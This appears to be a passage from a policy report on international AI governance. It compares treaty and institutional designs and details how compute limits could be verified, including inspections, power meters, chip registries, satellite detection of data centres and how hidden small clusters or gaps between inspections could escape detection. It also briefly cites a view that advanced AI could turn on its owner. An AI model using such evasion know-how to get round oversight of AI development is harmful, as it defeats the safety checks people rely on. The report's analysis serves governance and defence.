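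An inspector at a chemical plant can test a sample for a banned substance, but a data centre can use the same chips for a forbidden training run and a bank's customer service. The machines may hold the bank's confidential data, and an order to switch them off would also harm customers who had nothing to do with the violation. An AI agency would need ways to check one activity without seeing or stopping the others.

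The institution would also need staff who understand the newest models, but companies can pay them more. Wasil and colleagues suspect that such people would be more attracted to an organisation with a positive project than to one that only polices.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than firms or AI projects. They draw on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries that do not meet them.

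Suppose a country lets its companies publish hacking models without testing them. Assessors from the organisation examine its regulator and refuse a certificate. Certified countries then stop importing goods whose supply chains contain that country's AI, and stop selling it specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that certified countries might have to apply both restrictions to keep their own certificates, so that none could profit by trading with a country the others had cut off. The uncertified country's exporters and data-centre owners now want their government to tighten its licensing.

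This design does not depend on the Security Council, since each certified country enforces the standard at its own border. It also keeps foreign inspectors out of most companies, because national regulators do the daily supervision. AI supply chains span many countries, as GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* observes, so losing certified suppliers and customers would hurt most developers.

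The import ban looks like the weakest part of the scheme. A customs officer can identify a chip but can't tell whether a gearbox was designed abroad with an uncertified model. As civilian use spreads, nearly every product will involve some AI in its design or production. A strict ban would then amount to an embargo on the whole country, while a loose one would rely on exporters' own declarations. An embargo might work against a small economy, but few governments would impose one on the United States or China.

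The proposal covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, and that governments often don't publish the rules for those fields. A country could therefore earn its certificate while its cyber command used the grid-hacking model abroad.

### A framework convention with later protocols

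Cass-Beggs and colleagues, at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, propose building a treaty in stages. Governments would first sign a framework convention that sets out shared aims and principles and establishes a regular conference of members. They would then negotiate separate protocols with specific duties. The first would deal with catastrophic risks, and others might cover access to AI, military use or the concentration of power.

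The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence that meets a common standard. Only an international laboratory could build systems with higher but still tolerable risk. The protocol would ban anyone from building systems with unacceptable risk until better safeguards exist.

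Five bodies would run this system: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, the joint laboratory and an adjudicator for disputes. Suppose the council limits a licensed model's yearly risk of global catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, the figure nuclear plants typically have to meet for severe damage to a reactor's core. The commission's estimates for a proposed model range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to follow the most cautious estimate, here 1 in 1,000, so the national regulator refuses a licence and the company has to stop. The council may still authorise the joint laboratory to build the model if it finds the risk tolerable and the benefits large enough.

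The tiers are attractive because states can agree on urgent dangers before they agree on how to share wealth. They also suit very different futures. If safety research goes well, nearly everything could stay under national licensing, but if capabilities advance faster than the ability to control them, the same bodies could restrict far more.

But a government can sign the convention, attend the conferences and refuse every protocol that would burden it. The 1985 ozone convention led to a protocol with binding limits in 1987, but the 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, which took until 2005 to enter into force and which the United States never ratified. AI looks more like climate in this respect, because the restrictions would fall on an industry that governments are eager to expand.

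Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the science of estimating these risks is at an early stage. In the example, the estimates differ by a factor of 100, and the developer's whole business depends on which one the commission accepts. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also leave open how to persuade states to join institutions that would limit their own investment in AI.

### A set of overlapping institutions

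The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that no single body could handle AI and that the world would probably get a "regime complex" instead. A regime complex is a collection of institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, scientific panels, funds, development banks and networks of cities. Carnegie gives the AI regime complex four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security.

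Under this design, governments can work on several problems at once and choose suitable members for each. A scientific panel can admit everyone, while talks on military AI include only the countries with the relevant forces. Governments don't have to wait for a treaty to make progress, since a non-binding norm can start in one forum and another can later add it to its rules.

Wassenaar's troubles partly support this approach. When Russia blocked updates to its lists, other members imposed new export controls outside the arrangement. If they had relied entirely on one institution, Russia could have stopped them.

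The same flexibility helps a government that wants to avoid a rule. The Carnegie Endowment warns of forum shopping, in which a dissatisfied country turns to a friendlier body or creates a rival one. Governments can already take related questions to China's organisation in Shanghai or to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that had 24 members in June 2026 (The National, 2026). Nobody is responsible for the gaps between institutions. The existing arrangements already amount to a regime complex, yet none of them forbids publishing a dangerous model's weights or limits a race between developers. Adding another institution helps only if somebody has first identified what the existing ones leave out.

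### A US-China agreement that others join

Scher and colleagues propose making the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, with a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, and the wider coalition would include as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer parties must approve each change.

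If the council lowers the compute limit, the United States, China and the other members each order their own developers to comply, and inspectors check the data centres. A country outside the coalition loses access to AI chips and may face sanctions. If it still tries to build superintelligence, members may disrupt the project.

The best argument for this order is that any narrower arrangement would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries would last until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The United States and China could therefore gain more time than any other pair of governments, and could use it to bring in all the others.

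Plan A also begins with these two countries. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the plan in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario and a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040.

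Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their write-up of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, list the plan's four principles: slow down research, make it public, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. The agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and every other country would be able to see what those companies were doing.

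For reversibility, the parties must be able to destroy computing capacity built after the deal if the deal collapses. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both might build their new centres in third countries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

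Scher and colleagues' research ban would require their institution to decide which projects it covers. Plan A would instead publish research so that outsiders can notice dangerous work and object to it. One objection, raised in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, is that publication could give everyone an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. An author replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

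Plan A is least developed on what happens after an objection. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American ones want a ban, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that such an agreement only gives the powers better information for pressuring each other. Governments that had made their data centres vulnerable to each other would want to know how to settle a dispute before anyone destroyed anything. The critic thinks Plan A lacks a procedure for this because one acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

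One of Plan A's creators answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and still considered public research with case-by-case bargaining an improvement on the present. That may be true, but the START commission, which also had two parties and decided by consensus, stopped working when relations between them collapsed over Ukraine, a dispute unrelated to the treaty's limits. Negotiators could borrow the OPCW's approach and agree to keep a disputed training method on hold for, say, 90 days while a joint panel examines it. Both sides would then know in advance what happens if the presidents are tied, though either could abuse the rule to delay its rival.

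Kokotajlo also thinks the nuclear comparison understates the leaders' own interest in a deal. He believes that advanced AI could turn on the country that owns it, and that a president could use it to take over the government at home. A nuclear arsenal poses little risk of either. This argument will persuade only leaders who share his fears. The team gives Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

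### Who gets a seat

The five designs differ most in their membership. Two governments can agree on a number quickly if they want to, but everyone else has to live with the result. Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a small, unrepresentative group in rich countries now makes decisions that could put people everywhere at risk. A US-China council would replace company executives with two governments, which would be some improvement for Americans and Chinese people but less of one for the rest of the world.

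A universal body is more legitimate because the people exposed to the risk have some say. But it can deadlock, and dropping the requirement for consensus doesn't fully solve that. If two-thirds of 190 countries voted for a compute limit that the United States and China opposed, the limit would be formally valid but have no effect in the data centres it was meant to control. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore propose that a core group adopt the safety protocol first and that it eventually apply to everyone.

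Middle powers, meaning countries with real economic or technical weight but no leading AI developer, worry about depending on others for advanced AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, and that in 2025 American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure and China nearly $100 billion. It urges what it calls "bridge powers" to build advanced AI together before they become more dependent, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It says a partnership would also give its members more influence in global AI governance.

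Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that industrial AI is a more realistic opening, since Europe, Japan, South Korea and others already have strong manufacturing, robotics and semiconductor firms. It recommends binding, reciprocal public procurement, in which governments agree to buy from one another's suppliers. This would give middle powers less influence over frontier models than their own joint project might. But a joint frontier project would add another competitor to the race that Scher and colleagues want to stop, so its members would strengthen their claim to a seat partly by making the race harder to end.

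Some middle powers already have leverage because the advanced chip industry depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A limit on compute is much easier to enforce with help from their governments, which can reasonably ask for a vote in return. Plan A and the proposal by Scher and colleagues both allow for their participation.

Developing countries rarely have such leverage, and many have different priorities. The Carnegie Endowment notes that prominent initiatives have underrepresented them and that their own policy debates have focused more on how AI could help development. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures from 2023 showing that 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. These countries have little reason to join an agreement that offers them only restrictions on models they can't yet build. The IAEA and the OPCW help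 members with peaceful uses of the technologies these agencies oversee, and an AI body could offer computing time, training or access to tested models.

Members can have different roles in different decisions. The states with leading developers and key chip suppliers could revise a compute limit, an elected board could hear complaints that those states had set it unfairly, and every member could receive warnings and test results. The IAEA's board has 13 reserved seats and 22 elected ones, which shows that states will accept unequal roles when the rules state them clearly.

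### The danger of a powerful central body

An institution strong enough to stop a developer would also be a target for capture. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse several parts of their plan, including centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. To limit abuse of the agreement, they suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and openness about how authorities use those powers.

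That comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. People who doubt it will come soon would be accepting definite surveillance to avoid a speculative danger, and would want stronger safeguards than a promise of transparency.

The critic of Plan A raises the same concern about privacy. Under the plan, governments would monitor AI use in readable form at the data centres, while a limited number of chips would serve customers without keeping records. According to the critic, the caps are 100,000 H100-equivalents with full privacy, 100 million with partial privacy and 100 billion with none. If the parties reached all three caps, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy, in a world where most work is done through AI. The critic adds that nothing in the plan would force the two governments to provide even that much privacy.

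In reply, the plan's co-author argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how developers trained it. He also said that the plan would still work with much more private use and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. Another commenter doubted that any safeguard would last. This commenter argued that every plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version that concentrates power in the people who carry it out, and that they will prefer that version.

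The objection is strongest when the same governments write the rules, hold the data and judge complaints. Separating these roles would help, for instance by letting countries outside the core group choose the adjudicator or end an emergency power after a fixed period. Collecting less information would help more, because a body can't misuse records it never had. For the grid agreement, testers need access to the model and inspectors may need to count chips, but neither has any reason to read what customers ask the model.

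## Verifying that states comply

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what it restricts. Parts of the grid-hacking agreement are easy to check, because anyone can download a published model and run the agreed hacking test on it. A limit on training compute is harder to check. A developer can train a forbidden model and never release it, so inspectors have to find out what the developer has used its chips for.

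Koopmanschap and Barten divide that task into three problems, each about a different group of chips:

- chips in monitored facilities, which must not do forbidden work;
- newly made chips, which must all go into monitored facilities;
- existing chips that nobody declared, which somebody has to find.

Strong checks on one kind of violation don't make up for weak checks on another. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites, 90% of diversions of new chips, and 30% of undeclared sites. A state trying to avoid detection would build an undeclared site, and would have about a 30% chance of being caught.

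### From declaration to finding

A check starts with organisations declaring which large clusters they own and what they have used them for. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and, for the last 90 days, one training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half an agreed limit of 10²⁵. At the practical speed used earlier, the chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so the training run accounts for only 16% of their capacity. The company says it used the rest to answer customers' requests.

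Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors determine three things about such a site: whether the chips did the declared work, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the chips did anything else. Inspectors first need to know that the chips are there.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how a site inspection would work. They wrote for American officials who enforce export rules, but they expect the same methods to help monitor an international agreement. The company first sends its shipping records, a map of the racks and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then visit and check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory. They can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a reliable record of which chips should be there. The American government's current records mostly show what exporters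 have shipped over time, not what each site holds now.

Inspectors can detect a large gap with a fairly small sample. If 5% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% are missing, inspectors need to sample about 300 for the same chance of detection. This assumes that they can recognise a genuine, working chip. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro staged non-working replicas for an inspection after the real equipment had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that equipment runs, look for altered labels and check the identity of the people who show them round.

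Inspectors also need to know how the chips were used. Suppose they verify the training run, but power readings leave 8% of the chips' time unexplained. The cause could be inefficient software, a bad meter or a hidden job. At worst, the chips performed an extra 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far enough below a limit of 10²⁵ that inspectors could ignore the discrepancy. Under the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, that many extra operations would be a serious violation, so inspectors would have to investigate.

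For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome steps. Inspectors can ask for an explanation, investigate that one point, apply a more intrusive check to part of the site, demand a temporary pause, or recommend a partial penalty. It may also be unclear who is to blame, since the computing job could belong to a cloud customer whose government knew nothing about it. A duty to report would help. The cloud company and its government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so their silence would count against them.

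### Tools for monitored facilities

Human inspectors are the most basic tool. Scher and colleagues would first give them continuous physical access to the chips, because an owner could otherwise refuse to install monitoring software without outsiders knowing. Video inspections cost less, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that they are easier to stage. If inspectors can't get enough assurance about some chips, the agreement could require the operator to turn those chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

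Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working, but not precisely enough to verify some limits. If measurements at a data centre with 100,000 H100s are accurate to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. Those chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days, and 10²⁶ in a year and seven months.

Software can also use power and network readings to guess what kind of work the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs were undeclared training runs and the classifier were right about 95% of each kind, it would flag about 59 jobs, about 50 of them wrongly. To improve the method, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*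 (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that the operator run its usual, permitted jobs while an inspector temporarily has access to the code. The inspector would train the classifier on the readings from those jobs, and inspectors would need to look at the code again only if later readings no longer matched them.

Network taps record the data itself. The best place for a tap is between individual chips, but Baker and colleagues note that this would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler option of tapping the link between the data centre's clusters and the outside world. The tap produces raw evidence of what went in and out, but inspectors would still need other methods to decide whether the work complied.

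Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records the data used between copies. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, start from the saved weights, train on the recorded data and see whether they arrive at approximately the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about three days. Inspectors can use this method to show that a declared run is genuine, but not to detect a run that the developer left out. Researchers still need better tests for fabricated records.

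The most ambitious tools are built into the chips. A chip could count its own operations, sign a record of each job, or stop working without a current licence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. Baker and colleagues found that security features in chips have a mixed record, and that individual researchers with little money have defeated some from leading companies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after they have made the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

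### What exists and what engineers must still develop

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already have a working version, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms that matter most to a limit on compute.

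| Tool | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Which chips are present | Currently deployable | Labour-intensive; not continuous |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much work a site does | Currently deployable | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate evasion |
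| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | Near-term | Only as good as its records |
| Location checks by signal delay | That a chip is near a trusted server | Near-term | Works only once the chip is running |
| Re-running declared training | That a declared run is genuine | Requires R&D | Fabricated records may pass |
| Operation counts on the chip | How much compute a job used | Requires R&D | Owner has physical control of the chip |
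| Approval of each large run by several governments | That all parties agreed to a run | Speculative | No prototype |

The tools that are ready now mostly count chips or roughly estimate activity. A treaty limit depends on measuring how much compute a particular run used, and the tools for that still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a way to count compute on the chip itself, and that the technology would take another four years to become widespread. If they started at the end of 2026, it would come into general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By the earlier date, if efficiency tripled every year, a developer would need about 1/420 of the compute it needs today for the same capability.

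Some methods that rely on people could start much sooner. Baker and colleagues propose programmes that let employees report violations confidentially, with regular in-person meetings so that employers can't easily silence them. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Both methods have precedents and need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes people for talking to foreigners.

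A first agreement would therefore have to rely on people, paperwork and rough measurements. These may be good enough if the limit leaves plenty of room for error, but not if it is so low that a small part of one data centre could exceed it.

### How often inspectors need to visit

A site with 10,000 H100s, each running at the same practical speed (40% of a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second), needs about 289 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years later, for the reasons given in the discussion of thresholds, the same capability might need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ or 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same chips about 32 or 8 days.

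If inspectors come on a fixed date every three months, they will find the 289-day run in progress, but either shorter run could start and finish between visits. Unannounced visits are better. If inspectors arrive at random times, once every T days on average, the chance of at least one visit during a run of D days is 1 − e^(−D/T).

| Length of the run | Visits every 90 days on average | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
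|---|---|---|---|
| 289 days | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 32 days | 30% | 66% | 99% |
| 8 days | 9% | 23% | 68% |

These are only the chances that inspectors are present during the run, and they might still not notice it. If efficiency improves at the slower rate, inspectors would have to go from quarterly to weekly visits in two years to keep roughly the same assurance. At the faster rate, even weekly visits would miss about a third of the runs. A site with 100,000 H100s would finish each run ten times faster, and the shortest run would take less than a day.

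Occasional visits can't enforce a compute limit at a large site by themselves. They have to be combined with equipment that keeps recording between visits and shows whether anyone has tampered with it. An inspector who reads three months of reliable power and network records can discover an eight-day training run, but by then the developer may have had the model for 82 days. Late discovery may be enough if the aim is to punish a violation, and the prospect of it may deter some developers. But if one forbidden model could do irreversible harm, inspectors need to be on site all the time, or the equipment needs to raise an alarm within hours.

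### Bringing new chips under monitoring

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main bottlenecks. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new frontier chip before it is sold.

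Under the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a registry would track each chip through testing and packaging until a monitored facility installs it. If factories recorded 50,000 new chips and monitored facilities reported receiving 49,200, investigators would look for the other 800. Someone who had put all 800 in one place could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 days but would need about a year for 10²⁵.

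Chips are hardest to track after they leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald report that a few large distributors supply a great many resellers around the world, and that paper records can be forged. They describe two further checks that governments could introduce in about a year. In one, an auditor demands the return of a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a buyer who has secretly sold them would struggle to do. In the other, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

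Koopmanschap and Barten think this problem is solvable today because the chip industry is so concentrated that governments could stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Their judgement covers technical feasibility but not law, commerce or sovereignty. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to agree to restrict some of their most valuable companies. China would have to admit inspectors to the domestic chip industry it is building to escape American pressure.

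The concentration may not last, either. Ansari found that assessments of Chinese chipmaking range from "generations behind" in key areas to nearly level with recent Western designs. If China builds its own complete supply chain, inspectors will have more factories to watch, and foreign governments will no longer be able to halt production by withholding equipment. A registry is most useful if it starts before that happens, because every chip made before it starts falls under the third and hardest problem.

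### Finding chips that nobody declared

The best public figures on existing chips come from Epoch AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten use them to estimate how much could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

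Knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified from permits, company documents and satellite images contain only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. But Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, and owners would declare many of the others when they joined an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could also trace most of the unattributed chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

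Inspectors can also look for the buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, all of which turns into heat, so its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly find facilities of this size. The cooling equipment at a site a tenth as large looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site a hundredth as large looks like any other building. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a small cluster.

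The 10,000 figure is based on one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, it found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do much better, as might a researcher who tried harder to find small sites. Deliberate concealment lowers the chance of detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

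The next table compares these detection limits with the time a hidden site would need for a forbidden run, assuming the same practical speed as before.

| H100s at the site | Visible from outside, if nobody hides it | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
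| 100 | No | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

A ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP looks enforceable on these figures, because a site small enough to go unnoticed would take years to break it. A hidden site of 1,000 chips would need most of a year to break a ban at 10²⁵, which gives other methods time to work, but only a month to break one at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would pair the 10²⁴ limit with a ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a site within the cap could not break the limit quickly. But satellites can reliably find only sites with more than 600 times as many chips, so enforcing the cap would have to depend on sales records, the registry and informants.

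Informants are more useful against large projects. The GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, the Llama 3 paper 529 and the Gemini paper 1,254. If 100 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 63%. With 20 people it is 18%. Baker and colleagues note that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, which would make informants less useful just as models become more dangerous. National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's cooperation, but smaller states would have to trust what the United States or China told them.

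Monitoring can be useful even if it misses some small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that it would at least keep a forbidden training method off the monitored chips, which under most plausible agreements include those in all the largest data centres. A violator could use the method only on the few chips it had hidden.

A more basic objection is that developers are learning to train one model across many places over ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with 10 billion weights this way, though it isn't clear whether the approach can keep up with the largest models. Today's frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, so for now Milton Mueller, a critic Ansari cites, goes too far in arguing that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require control over all of the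 world's computers. But Ansari thinks that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade, and an agreement that relies on finding buildings may stop working by then.

### Commercial and military secrets

Giving inspectors more access also increases the risks to those being inspected. An inspector who can see a model's weights could steal them. Training code reveals techniques that a company has spent years developing, and customer data may be private or protected by law. Governments worry about sabotage as well as theft, since a foreign monitoring device inside a data centre might have hidden functions. Similar fears helped defeat the verification protocol for biological weapons.

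The usual reply is that inspectors can get the answers they need without seeing the underlying data. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some recent chips, lets two parties agree on a program, feed it encrypted data and receive only the result. A developer could supply its model and an inspector a secret hacking test, and the program would output "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a small version of this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues also describe a physical alternative, in which the inspecting side provides and protects the computers and the developer controls everything that leaves the room.

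Limiting how much data the monitoring equipment can send out protects a model's weights very well. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, so copying it at one kilobyte a day would take more than 500,000 years. The limit protects ideas much less, because a kilobyte holds about 150 words, which may be enough to describe a new training technique. An automatic test that returns one agreed answer is therefore safer for the developer than a human expert who studies intermediate results, but the expert is more likely to notice something unexpected. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the expert's job, since their operators could afterwards erase everything the systems had learned.

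A weakness of this reply is that it depends partly on technology from the lower half of the readiness table. Chips that can't yet prove to a hostile government what they did can't reliably protect secrets from it either. In the meantime, the parties would have to rely on older precautions, such as escorting inspectors everywhere, as was done with nuclear inspectors, and letting both sides examine a monitoring device before anyone installs it. Governments have accepted the exposure of sensitive locations when they thought the agreement was worth it. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

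How much inspectors need to see also depends on the rule. To enforce a compute limit, they can often rely on chip counts, power readings and reruns of a few training intervals. Enforcing a ban on research requires seeing far more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers running classifiers over all user inputs and model outputs to catch people who use AI for forbidden research. Even if no human read the text, governments would have a system for searching nearly all conversations with AI. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, and that better engineering can't remove the political objections. The strongest objection is to chips that a foreign authority can switch off, since they would give the few countries that produce chips power over all the others.

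Military data centres are the hardest case. A government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into the building where its cyber command works, but if the agreement exempts military sites altogether, a cheating state will train the forbidden model in one. Negotiators could instead allow each side a fixed number of uninspected chips. If the number were 1,000 H100s, the exempt chips would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the exemption would barely weaken a limit set at that level. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips could train a model that exceeded it every month.

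## Making compliance worthwhile and planning for exit

An agreement can hold even if inspectors miss some violations, as long as each party expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. That depends on what restraint is worth to the party, how likely inspectors are to catch a breakout, and how the other parties would respond if they did.

### Why countries that want restraint may still race

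Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pause the development of more capable AI. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, which costs more and is more likely to end in catastrophe. But each would do best if it alone advanced and worst if it alone paused. Gan (2026) gives these outcomes illustrative values in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In each cell, country A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B advances |
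|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. A does better by advancing in both cases, and the same is true for B. They therefore both advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by both pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking doesn't solve it, because each side can understand the whole table and still have a reason to advance.

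Countries that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer, because a country that cheats today loses the others' cooperation tomorrow. In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) points out that this requires patient players, a game with no end, and actions that everyone can observe, and argues that AI development doesn't meet these requirements. Inspections can make actions easier to observe, but they can't help if a government believes that one successful breakout would settle the contest for good.

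Gan derives the payoffs by assuming that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4. If both countries pause or both race, each gets half of that control. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival waits | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
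| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits and the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A joint pause is therefore worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of this and lower costs for 0.6. The countries can spend some of that gain on monitoring.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

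In Gan's game, the two countries agree on a level of monitoring and pay for it in advance. Each then chooses to pause or to advance in secret. While a secret programme is running, inspectors discover it at an average rate of m findings a month. If they discover it within the response window of w months, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the country that cheated gets 3.2.

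The chance that inspectors find nothing within the window is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if its average result is no better than complying:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.383, so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w.

The cost of monitoring doesn't appear here because each country has already paid it and can't get it back by cheating. It matters earlier, when they decide whether to sign. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27m. A country signs only if cooperation still beats racing after that payment, so 2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, and consent requires

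m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

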